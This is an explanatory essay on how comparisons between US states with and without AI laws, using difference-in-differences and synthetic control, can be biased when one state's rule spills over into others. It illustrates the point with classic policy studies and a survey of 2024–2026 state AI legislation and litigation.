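# Can Differences Between State AI Rules Show What the Rules Do When Their Effects Cross State Lines?

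## How researchers compare states, and what they must assume

American states regulate artificial intelligence separately and at different times, so researchers can try to measure a rule's effect by comparing states that have it with states that don't. Economists have studied minimum wages, cigarette taxes and public health insurance this way. The method works only if the rule doesn't affect the comparison states, which is harder to believe for a rule about software that one firm sells in all fifty states than for a rule about smoking in restaurants.

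"AI rule" here covers four kinds of state law. Some require developers, the firms that build AI models, to take steps such as publishing safety plans. Some require businesses that use AI to take steps such as checking hiring software for bias. Others restrict a particular use, such as chatbots that offer therapy, or require firms to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. One statute can do several of these things, and it is risky to count them all as the same "AI law". Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, warn against this in studies of state policy. Their example is the state database of prescriptions for drugs such as opioids. Some states make prescribers or pharmacists check the database each time, while others only make them register. Studies suggest that mandatory checks change opioid prescribing more, so an average over both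 kinds of law would not describe the effect of either.

### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a state passes a rule on hiring software, and a year later 42% of its employers use AI to screen job applicants. To know what the rule did, a researcher would need the share who would have used AI in that state that year without the rule. Statisticians call these two figures potential outcomes, and the effect of the rule is the difference between them. Researchers can observe only the first, so they compare states to estimate the second.

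A state's own past is a poor guide to what would have happened there without the rule. If 40% of its employers used AI before a restriction and 42% did afterward, it would be odd to conclude that the restriction encouraged AI use, because AI was spreading everywhere. Comparing the state with other states at a single point in time is also a poor guide, because states differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change in places without the rule from the change in places with it.

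| Employers using AI to screen applicants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated state | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| Other states | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Difference | 0 | −4 points | **−4 points** |

The other states' rise of 6 points stands in for what the regulated state would have done, which puts the missing figure at 40 + 6 = 46%. The actual figure is 42%, so the estimated effect is minus 4 points. Both groups happen to start level here, and a single look after the law would have given the same answer. Had the other states gone from 50% to 56% instead, that single look would show a gap of 14 points, while difference-in-differences would still give minus 4. (All this supposes that the rule changed nothing in the other states; if it did, the same minus 4 has at least three different readings.)

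The design goes back to the 1840s, and Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it the most common way of estimating causal effects in the social sciences today. Their example is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which 22 states opened to more adults in 2014. They compare 978 counties in those states with 1,222 counties in states that had not done so by 2019. Between 2013 and 2014, the death rate among adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 9.3 per 100,000 in the average expansion county and by 9.1 in the average comparison county, so the estimated effect is close to zero (0.1, calculated from unrounded figures). When they weight counties by population, the rises are 3.7 and 6.3, and the estimate becomes 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.5.

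Both calculations are valid, but one describes the average county and the other the average adult. The same choice will matter a lot for AI rules, because states differ so much in population. California was one of the 22 states that expanded Medicaid in 2014, but it had 27.7% of their adults.

### Parallel trends

Researchers infer from the 6-point rise in other states that this state would also have risen by 6 points without its rule. In doing so, they assume what economists call parallel trends: without the rule, the treated and comparison places would have changed by the same amount, however much their levels differ.

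Whether parallel trends is plausible depends partly on why a state passed its law, and Baker and colleagues examine which reasons cause problems. If a legislature acts on a long-standing feature of its state, such as a death rate that has been high for decades, subtracting "before" from "after" removes the permanent part of the difference, and parallel trends can still hold. If it acts because last year was unusually bad, conditions tend to return to normal with or without a law, so the recovery is wrongly attributed to the law. The same problem arises when a state regulates hiring software right after a sudden jump in its use.

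The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. If one state goes from 40% to 46% and another from 20% to 26%, their trends are parallel in percentage points but not in proportional terms, since the first rose by 15% and the second by 30%.

No test can settle whether this assumption holds, because part of it is about what would have happened without the law. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They check whether the two groups of states are similar in characteristics such as income and unemployment, and above all whether their outcomes followed similar trends before the law. If the trends were similar for a decade, it is more plausible that they would have stayed similar without the law.

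### When no other state is a good match: synthetic control

Sometimes the years before a policy clearly show that the trends were not parallel, and California's tobacco control programme is a classic example. In November 1988 the state's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. Cigarette sales per person had already been falling faster in California than elsewhere, and by 1988 they were about 27% higher in the rest of the country, so the national average could not show what would have happened in California without the programme.

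In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) built a better comparison by combining other states. They excluded the District of Columbia and 11 states that had adopted similar policies: four with large tobacco-control programmes and seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. The remaining 38 states formed the donor pool, the untreated places from which a researcher may build the comparison.

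The researchers then give each donor state a weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A computer searches for the weights that make the weighted average of the donor states most similar to California before the law in cigarette prices, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. Characteristics that predict smoking better count for more in this comparison. The researchers set the importance of each characteristic by how closely the resulting average tracks California's cigarette sales from 1970 to 1988.

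The search gave Utah a weight of 0.334, Nevada 0.234, Montana 0.199, Colorado 0.164 and Connecticut 0.069. The other 33 states got zero. The fit was good: 90.1 packs per person in the real California in 1988 and 91.6 in the synthetic one, against 114.2 for the average donor state. After the law, the estimated effect in any year *t* is just the gap between the two:

effect in year *t* = California's sales in year *t* − (0.334 × Utah's sales + 0.234 × Nevada's + 0.199 × Montana's + 0.164 × Colorado's + 0.069 × Connecticut's)

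By 2000 the gap was about 26 packs per person a year. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Abadie and colleagues ran the same procedure on each of the 38 donor states as though it had passed the law. For every state, they divided the size of the mismatch after 1988 by its size before. California's ratio was about 130, higher than any other state's. If one picked the "treated" state at random, the probability of getting a ratio that large would be 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

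Synthetic control is now common in economics. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, says this is because the method is transparent and easy to interpret. It relaxes the parallel trends assumption, but researchers must still assume that a mix of states that tracked California before the law would have kept tracking it without the law. A long record of close fit makes that believable, and Abadie and colleagues had nineteen years of it. Very few measures of AI use go back that far.

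### Many states, many dates

When one state passes a law alone, as California did in 1988, other states usually copy it before long, at different times. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, use the term staggered adoption for settings where places adopt a policy at different dates and then keep it. Medicaid expansion is again an example. Twenty-two states expanded in 2014, three more in 2015 and two in 2016. Others joined as late as 2023, and ten still had not expanded in 2024.

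Nearly all state laws spread in this way, because each legislature has its own calendar and politics. Researchers who study state laws therefore usually work with staggered adoption. This has an advantage over a single before-and-after comparison. A local recession might coincide with one state's law, but an unrelated shock is unlikely to coincide with the law's adoption in many states across different years.

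Baker and colleagues recommend splitting such data into small comparisons like the hiring table above. Researchers compare the states that adopted a law in a given year with states that had not yet adopted it, then average the results across years. For a long time economists instead put everything into one regression, which could give badly wrong estimates. The regression partly uses states that already have the law as a comparison for later adopters. If the law's effect grows over time, the regression treats the growth in the early states as an ordinary trend and subtracts it from the effect in the later ones. The final estimate can even have the wrong sign.

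Dividing the data properly solves that problem but leaves another. When the tenth state adopts an AI rule, the forty comparison states don't have the rule, but they may already be affected by the rules in the nine states that adopted earlier.

### No interference

The no-interference assumption is that one place's outcome does not depend on another place's rule. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) traces its formal statement to David Cox in 1958. Donald Rubin later made it one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The other half is that the treatment has no hidden versions, an assumption that fails when a researcher groups different laws under one label. A spillover is an effect of one state's rule on outcomes in another, and it violates the no-interference assumption.

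Researchers discuss parallel trends at length but often don't state their assumption that one state's rule has no effect on outcomes in other states. The usual notation builds this assumption in. It gives each state only two potential outcomes, "the outcome in state *i* with the rule" and "the outcome in state *i* without it", and neither depends on what the state's neighbours do. Athey and Imbens point out that their own notation has this effect. Baker and colleagues state in a footnote that Medicaid expansion in neighbouring counties must not affect deaths in a given county. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, list five influential recent papers on the method that never mention the assumption.

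Parallel trends can hold even when the no-interference assumption fails, as a famous study of the minimum wage illustrates. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania just before the rise and again seven to eight months later. The average number of full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey, a gain of 0.59, and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania, a loss of 2.16. Difference-in-differences gives 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 extra workers per restaurant, and Card and Krueger concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment.

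Now suppose that without the new wage, employment would have stayed flat in both states, so that the trends are perfectly parallel. Pennsylvania still lost 2.16 workers per restaurant, possibly because, as Mealli and Viviens suggest, Pennsylvanians crossed the border to work for New Jersey's better pay. If so, the law added 0.59 workers per restaurant in New Jersey and removed 2.16 in Pennsylvania, and most of the 2.75 figure is Pennsylvania's loss. Nobody knows whether this happened. A regional downturn that hit both states would produce the same four averages, and in that case Card and Krueger's reading would be right.

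Synthetic control depends just as much on no interference, and it can be more fragile because a few states carry most of the weight. In their tobacco study, Abadie and colleagues acknowledge that anti-smoking feeling might have spread from California to the donor states, or that tobacco firms might have moved advertising money out of those states to fight in California. Either would have lowered smoking in the donor states and made the law's estimated effect too small. If Californians bought their cigarettes across the border, the estimate would be too large. Abadie and colleagues judged the problem minor, partly because most Californians live far from a cheaper state. But Nevada's weight was 0.234, so every extra pack per person sold there because of the law would add almost a quarter of a pack to the estimated effect. In *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover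 Effects*, Cao and Dowd (2019) later re-analysed the programme with such spillovers in mind.

Data from before a law can warn researchers that parallel trends may not hold, but they mostly can't warn of spillovers, because a spillover from a rule begins when the rule does (or when firms start to prepare for it). Two states may follow the same trend for ten years whether the coming law will affect only one of them or change business practice in both. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, studied a special economic zone in the Italian region of Campania, which from 2018 gave tax credits to firms in chosen export industries. They compared these firms with firms in other industries, and Campania with Sicily, whose own zone came later. The data for 2013 to 2017 were consistent with the usual assumptions, and a standard analysis put the gain in employment at about 5.5%.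 When they allowed for spillovers onto Campanian industries outside the scheme, such as shipbuilding and transport, the gain was 6.8%, and those other industries had grown by 3.8% because of the zone. Part of the comparison group had therefore benefited from the policy, which data from before 2018 could not have shown.

Staggered adoption complicates this a little because a state that adopts in 2027 may already have been affected by the 2025 adopters' rules for two years. Spillovers can therefore appear in its data before it has its own law. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) shows that the usual check of trends before adoption can fail even when the parallel trends assumption holds. A researcher who sees those trends diverge may then blame the choice of comparison states when the cause is another state's law.

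## How one state's AI rule can affect other states

Twenty-nine states passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). In all of 2025, 46 states passed 159. These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* gives only 175 laws for 2020 to 2025. The researchers started from a national database of about 1,500 bills and removed nearly 400 that were unrelated to AI. A study that marks each state as having or lacking "an AI law" would therefore classify different states as treated depending on which list it used.

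### The rules as of December 2026

The most prominent rules apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these firms to publish their plans for handling severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

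Other laws deal with particular uses. Illinois and Texas have had laws against discriminatory AI since the start of 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026). An Illinois employer can break the law if its AI has a discriminatory effect, while the Texas law requires intent. A law Utah passed in 2024 requires businesses to tell customers, if they ask, that they are dealing with generative AI. Minnesota has banned "nudification" tools, which add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Connecticut employers must now disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI or other technology drove the job cuts.

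States have passed the most new laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. California and New York passed the first two in 2025, and states added 14 companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026. Most of these laws require operators to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican-backed bills more often add strict age checks and parental oversight.

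| Start date | State | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Utah | Businesses using generative AI | Tell customers who ask |
| January 2026 | California | Frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
| January 2026 | Illinois, Texas | Employers (Illinois); developers and users of AI (Texas) | Avoid discriminatory AI |
| 1 August 2026 | Minnesota | Providers of image tools | Offer no nudification |
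| 1 October 2026 | Connecticut | Employers | Disclose AI's role in mass layoffs |
| 1 January 2027 | New York, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents; audits later in Illinois |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado | Makers and users of decision software; chatbot operators | Explain decisions; protect minors |
| 1 January 2027 | Connecticut | Companion chatbot operators | Protect users, especially children |

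Four states' AI rules start on the same day, so studies of them will get much less of the protection that staggered start dates usually give.

### Routes through firms and users

The simplest way for one state's rule to affect other states is through a shared product. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in all fifty states. If California's SB 53 leads a developer to test a model for longer before release, people in Ohio and California face the same delay and get the same better-tested model. Published information also reaches people in other states. Another California law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which anyone in the country can read. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, tried to stop the state from enforcing that law but lost its request for an early block in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California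 AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

With other products, a firm could treat each state differently but may choose not to. A chatbot operator could show the "not human" warning only to users in states that require it, but as more states pass such laws, showing it to everyone becomes the easier option. A later section covers the evidence on how often firms choose this approach, called nationwide compliance.

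In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado's 2024 AI act would regulate AI across the country. Because the act protected any "Colorado resident", xAI said, it applied wherever a system was developed or used, as long as the system affected one resident. xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, also said that the act would force it to alter Grok itself, and complained of "onerous, nationwide requirements", as quoted in News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. xAI made these arguments as a plaintiff claiming that the act unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, and no court has ruled on them.

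Industry's other common complaint is the opposite, that firms must follow a different rule in each state. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws warned of a patchwork of 50 regimes that firms, especially start-ups, would struggle to follow. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado raised a similar concern when he signed his state's act. But a patchwork is a burden mainly if firms adapt to each state separately. If every firm followed the strictest state's rule everywhere, it would in practice face one rule. Each complaint could be right about some duties, since a model's training is hard to vary by state and a website notice is easy to vary. But the two complaints imply very different spillovers, so a researcher can't accept both for the same rule.

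A firm may also withdraw from the state. Suppose a maker of hiring software stopped selling in Colorado because of the state's rules. An employer with offices in Denver and Salt Lake City would need a replacement in Denver, and might well switch in both cities so that its recruiters all use one system. Colorado's law would then change Utah's figures.

Displacement is the movement of regulated activity to states without the rule. In May 2025 Colorado's governor, attorney general and several other officials asked the legislature to delay the state's AI act so that it would not drive business out. Moving an office would not have helped a firm much, though, because the act's duties protected Colorado residents wherever the firm was based. The worry makes more sense for data centers, because states regulate them where they are built. Washington and Maine cut tax breaks for them in 2026, and Idaho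 limited where they can buy cooling water. If a company builds in a neighboring state instead, that state gets both the jobs and the demand for electricity, so the first state's law might raise power bills for the neighboring state's residents.

Users can get around a state's rule by appearing to be in another state. Colorado's new Chatbot Safety Act requires operators to estimate users' ages and protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. A teenager in Denver could use a VPN to appear to be in Kansas and keep the unrestricted version. If teenagers did this, the operator's location records would show chatbot use falling in Colorado and rising in Kansas, even if nobody in Kansas had changed their behavior, and the law would seem to have changed more in Colorado than it had.

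A rule can affect even people who never use the regulated product, through prices and competition. An Illinois audit costs a developer about the same whether it has ten thousand users in the state or a million. If the developer recovers that cost through a single national subscription price, customers in Iowa pay part of it. New York's revenue threshold spares smaller developers most of the expense, so they could win customers from larger rivals in every state. The threshold also lets researchers compare firms above and below it. Rules on pricing software could affect other states too. Connecticut and Nebraska both restricted AI-driven dynamic pricing in 2026, and a retail chain that sets prices with one system might change it for all its stores. Colorado's legislature also passed a bill on algorithmic prices and wages, but Governor Polis vetoed it (Vivek 2026, *Information Technology and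 Artificial Intelligence*).

### Legislatures copy each other

A rule can also spread without any firm reacting to it, because legislators borrow from other states. Most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on the California and New York laws of 2025. The Illinois frontier law also took elements from those two states and added an audit requirement, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). Connecticut borrowed only one part of the frontier laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

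The UC Davis researchers found that the enactment of AI laws in neighbouring states "significantly predicts" whether a state enacts its own. The result is preliminary, and they haven't reported the size of the effect. Neighbours also tend to share politics and industries, which could produce the same pattern even if states don't copy each other. Either way, someone comparing states will find that those most exposed to a neighbour's rule are also the most likely to adopt their own.

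Suppose that 20 states border an early adopter and 30 don't. Over the following year, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second pass a law. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Passed a law | No law |
|---|---|---|
| Borders an early adopter | 12 | 8 |
| Doesn't border one | 6 | 24 |

Two thirds of the states with a law (12 of 18) are also exposed to a neighbour's law, compared with a quarter of the states without one (8 of 32). Comparing the 18 with the 32 therefore mixes the effect of a state's own law with the effect of its neighbours' laws. To separate these effects, a researcher needs states with only one of the two, and here just 8 are exposed only to a neighbour's law and 6 have only their own. Stronger copying makes both groups smaller. They may not last long either, since the median AI law in the UC Davis data took 10 months to pass.

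Shared borders may not be the right measure of exposure. Eight of the 14 chatbot laws passed in 2026 came from states where Republicans control the governorship and both legislative chambers, although the laws were modeled on ones from California and New York. Copying also makes one law's effect harder to define. If Illinois legislated partly because California did, some of the Illinois law's effect is also part of the national effect of California's law.

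### Washington reacts to everyone at once

Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republican senators proposed a moratorium on these laws in a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court if they were more than "minimally burdensome". He also threatened to withhold broadband grants from states with AI laws. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework urging Congress to override state laws inconsistent with its approach.

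In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also codify existing federal AI programmes (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Leading members of both parties attacked it within days. In July a new Trump administration proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). There was still no federal AI law in October. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a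 federal standard could also follow.

The threats alone may have changed what states do. By 1 July, 29 states had passed an AI law in 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number but finds no simple pattern in which states held back. If the threat to broadband money mattered, states with more to lose should have passed fewer laws, but whether the averages fit that pattern depends on California. With California counted among the states without a new AI law, states with new laws had an average of $742.2 million in this funding, and states without them had $920.9 million. If California passes a law, as Babwah Brennen expected, the averages become $873.7 million and $779.6 million.

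Federal pressure probably also affected which subjects states chose to regulate. Trump's order exempted child safety and data centers, and states have been very active on both. So when one state's law leads to a federal response, that response can change which other states are in the "no law" group and what kind of law the rest pass. If the response changes outcomes equally in every state, comparing states won't detect the change, because the comparison subtracts whatever they have in common.

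### Colorado's law that never applied

It can be hard to tell even when a state was treated, as in Colorado. Governor Polis signed the original act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. It required developers and business users of "high-risk" systems, which make or heavily influence decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A business could show reasonable care by running a risk programme, assessing each system's impact, reviewing it yearly and letting people appeal to a human, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These duties were due to start on 1 February 2026.

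Officials began to back away almost immediately. Within weeks of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor announced that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start to 30 June 2026 through Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025). Then several things happened quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues to block the act |
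| 24 April 2026 | The US Justice Department asks to join xAI's side |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal magistrate judge suspends enforcement |
| 1 May 2026 | Legislators introduce a replacement, SB 26-189 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement |
| 11 August 2026 | Weiser's office files draft rules |
| 26 October 2026 | Scheduled date of the hearing on the rules |
| 1 January 2027 | The new duties begin |

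National Law Review describes the Justice Department's move as the department's first in a challenge to a state AI law. The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court over such a law, but the judge's order already listed the United States as a party. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the rewrite partly to federal pressure.

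The new act is much narrower. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* explains. Developers must give their business customers technical documentation. Those businesses must tell people when they are dealing with decision software and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the software's role within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the firm 60 days to fix it before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Researchers should take such details from the statute itself, because summaries of the act conflict. Mills, for example, reports that it still requires risk programmes and impact assessments.

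Businesses will have duties under Colorado's new act from 1 January, but the state may never be able to punish breaches that occur in the first weeks or months. A *Minute Order* (2026) by a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado limits enforcement of both the original law and any replacement passed in the same session, which includes the new act. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while the case continues. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Enforcement was still suspended on 8 October. National Law Review thinks that the rewrite makes many of xAI's claims moot, while McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act as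 well.

For Colorado, using the "effective date" in a legislative database would be a mistake, because no business had to do anything new on the dates listed. The official page for the 2024 act lists 17 May 2024, and the page for its replacement lists 14 May 2026. For the act that delayed the start, Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) lists 25 November 2025. The planned start dates of 1 February and 30 June 2026 would also be wrong, because the legislature postponed the first and repealed the act before the second.

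Using 1 January 2027, the obvious start date, requires assuming that outcomes don't respond to the law before then, which economists call no anticipation. But firms had two years' notice of the original act, and some evidently used it to prepare. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the replacement as a six-month reprieve for organisations that had been preparing for June, but doesn't give their number. If, for example, these preparations had already cut the use of AI in hiring by 2 percentage points by December 2026, and the full effect after January is 5 points, a researcher who uses December as the "before" measurement will find an effect of only 3 points.

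One fix is to use early 2024 as the baseline, before legislators introduced the original bill that April. The comparison then spans almost three years in which AI use changed enormously everywhere, so the parallel-trends assumption is harder to defend. It also combines the effects of two different laws. A firm might have built an impact-assessment system in 2025 and dropped it in May 2026, so the effect would have risen and then fallen before the new duties began. Most methods for staggered adoption assume that each state has a single start date and keeps its law afterward, so they can't represent this pattern.

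The best date probably depends on the outcome being studied. Compliance spending could respond from May 2024, while notices and human reviews should respond mainly from January 2027. For a study of the fear of penalties, the relevant date is the first day the state can pursue a violation, which nobody knows yet. A careful study would report results for more than one of these dates.

Companies' preparations for a state's rule can also affect other states. If a software company redesigned its hiring product for all its customers in 2025 to prepare for Colorado's law, employers in Kansas would have felt the effect of a law that never applied to anyone. A researcher who codes Colorado as untreated until 2027 would have no reason to look for that effect.

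## What a comparison estimates when the rule spills over

In the hiring example, the share of employers using AI rose by 2 points in the regulated state and by 6 points elsewhere, so difference-in-differences gave minus 4 points. Now suppose the rule could also change AI use in the other states. Parallel trends can still hold, meaning that without the rule, use would have risen by the same amount everywhere, which we call the common trend. In the regulated state, the rule adds its total effect to this trend. The total effect is the difference between actual AI use there and what it would have been without the rule. In the other states, the rule adds a spillover, which may be zero.

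change in the regulated state = common trend + total effect

change in the other states = common trend + average spillover

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the common trend:

estimate = total effect − average spillover on the comparison states

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proves this for spillovers of any form, and Mealli and Viviens reach the same result when nobody knows how the spillovers travel. The formula is the same whether firms, prices or shoppers carry the effect across the border.

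A comparison understates the size of a rule's effect if the rule moves other states in the same direction as the regulated one, and overstates it if the rule moves them in the opposite direction. The ordinary method seems to make both errors for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal program that began building dams in 1934 and gave factories cheap power. Butts compared counties inside the program's area with counties outside it from 1940 to 2000. The ordinary method showed a gain in manufacturing jobs of 5.6% per decade and a loss in farm jobs of 5.1%. But the program had also reduced jobs in counties within 50 miles of the area, by about 2.0% per decade in manufacturing and 3.7% in farming. Allowing for spillovers up to 200 miles away cut the manufacturing gain to 3.5% and raised the farm loss to 7.4%. The new manufacturing figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true gain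 could be zero.

Ignoring spillovers can even make a harmful policy look good. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* credits this point to a 2006 paper by Michael Sobel. For example, a rule might lead hiring software to wrongly reject more good applicants everywhere. The share rejected might rise by 1 percentage point in the regulated state, where sellers rush out a new version, and by 3 points elsewhere, because the sellers have moved their testers from the old version to the new one. Comparing the states would give an estimate of 1 − 3 = −2 points, so the rule would appear to reduce wrongful rejections.

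### Three situations that all give minus 4

The same formula applies to the hiring example. Both groups of states started at 40%, so without the rule they would have reached the same level. The last column shows the case where the regulated state has 10% of the country's employers.

| What the rule did in other states | AI use everywhere without the rule | Total effect | Spillover | Estimate | National effect |
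|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | −4 | 0 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Lowered use from 48% to 46% (nationwide compliance) | 48% | −6 | −2 | −4 | −2.4 |
| Raised use from 44% to 46% (displacement) | 44% | −2 | +2 | −4 | +1.6 |

Nationwide compliance would produce these percentages if some sellers dropped their screening feature for all customers instead of only those in the regulated state. Displacement would produce them if sellers who lost business in that state cut their prices elsewhere to replace it. In all three cases a researcher sees the same four percentages (40 and 42, 40 and 46), and the years before the law could look the same too. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the comparison, such as whether the software sold in Ohio changed when the rule took effect.

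The national effect combines the rule's effects in every state. Here it is 10% of the total effect plus 90% of the spillover. If the country has a million employers, the rule reduced the number using AI by 4,000 if nothing spilled over, and by 24,000 under nationwide compliance. With displacement, the rule increased the number by 16,000, even though it reduced AI use in the state that passed it.

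Since the total effect equals the estimate plus the spillover, the national effect can also be written this way:

national effect = regulated state's share × estimate + spillover

With a share of 10% and an estimate of minus 4 points, the first part is minus 0.4 points. A spillover of plus 0.4 points would cancel it, and few surveys could distinguish a change that small from everything else that affects AI use in a year. So for a rule in one small state, the national effect depends mostly on the spillover, which the comparison subtracts.

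If every seller changes its product for every customer, the spillover is as large as the total effect and the estimate is zero. It would be zero whether the rule cut AI use by 6 points in all fifty states, raised it by 10 points, or did nothing. I expect this problem to be worst for duties that a developer can hardly vary by state, such as testing a model before release, where a finding of "no effect" is almost uninformative. If only some sellers change their products nationwide, the estimate shrinks by the spillover's share of the total effect. In the table, the spillover under nationwide compliance is a third of the total effect, so the estimate is two thirds of it. Anyone willing to assume that fraction can work backward to the total effect.

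### The synthetic control version

A synthetic control replaces the simple average of the other states with a weighted one, so it subtracts a weighted average of their spillovers. *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2024) sets out the assumption this needs: in a world where no state had the rule, the weighted average of the donor states would have matched the treated state. Then

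estimate = total effect − (weight of donor 1 × its spillover + weight of donor 2 × its spillover + …)

Suppose Californians in the tobacco study had bought enough cigarettes in Nevada (weight 0.234) to raise sales there by 10 packs per person, and nothing had changed in the other 37 donor states. A simple average of all 38 would rise by 0.26 packs. The synthetic California would rise by 2.34 packs, about nine times as much, so the program's effect would look 2.34 packs larger than it was. If the Californians had instead shopped in one of the 33 states with a weight of zero, their purchases would have caused no error.

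When Cao and Dowd allowed for spillovers in this study, they found signs of them in most years after the tax, including in states that the original researchers had kept as donors. Their estimates of the fall in smoking were smaller for the first four years, possibly because of Nevada. They also warn that the search for weights can favor the wrong donor states, because a state may track the treated state closely through economic ties that can also carry spillovers. This seems quite likely to me for AI rules. The state whose use of hiring software best tracks Colorado's may do so because employers in both states buy from the same sellers.

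Reweighting the donor states cannot remove a spillover that is the same size in all of them. Because the weights add up to one, any weighted average of the donors includes the whole spillover, which the comparison then subtracts from the estimated effect. Cao and Dowd show that even their own method, which estimates spillovers along with the treatment effect, can't separate the two if the policy affects every donor state equally. The method can often handle a policy that reaches every donor, but the researcher then has to assume more about the pattern of spillovers, for example that they fade with distance.

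### When many states have the rule

With one regulated state, nobody else's rule affects it. By 2027 more than a dozen states will have laws on companion chatbots, and an operator's response to one of them may change what users see in the others. The total effect in a regulated state then has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + spillover from other states' rules

The direct effect is what the state's own rule adds, given the rules that other states already have, so its size depends on those other rules. Butts calls this the "switching effect" and uses "direct effect" only for states that no other rule reaches. In Butts's example, a new public library does more for an isolated town than for one whose residents already drive to the library in the next town. The fifteenth chatbot law could likewise do much less than the first, because operators would already have changed their apps.

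Putting this split into the formula gives

estimate = direct effect + spillover on regulated states − spillover on comparison states

In the best case for state comparisons, other states' rules affect regulated and comparison states equally, so the spillovers cancel and the estimate equals the direct effect. This can happen, but not when only one state has the rule, because then the comparison states receive a spillover and the regulated state doesn't.

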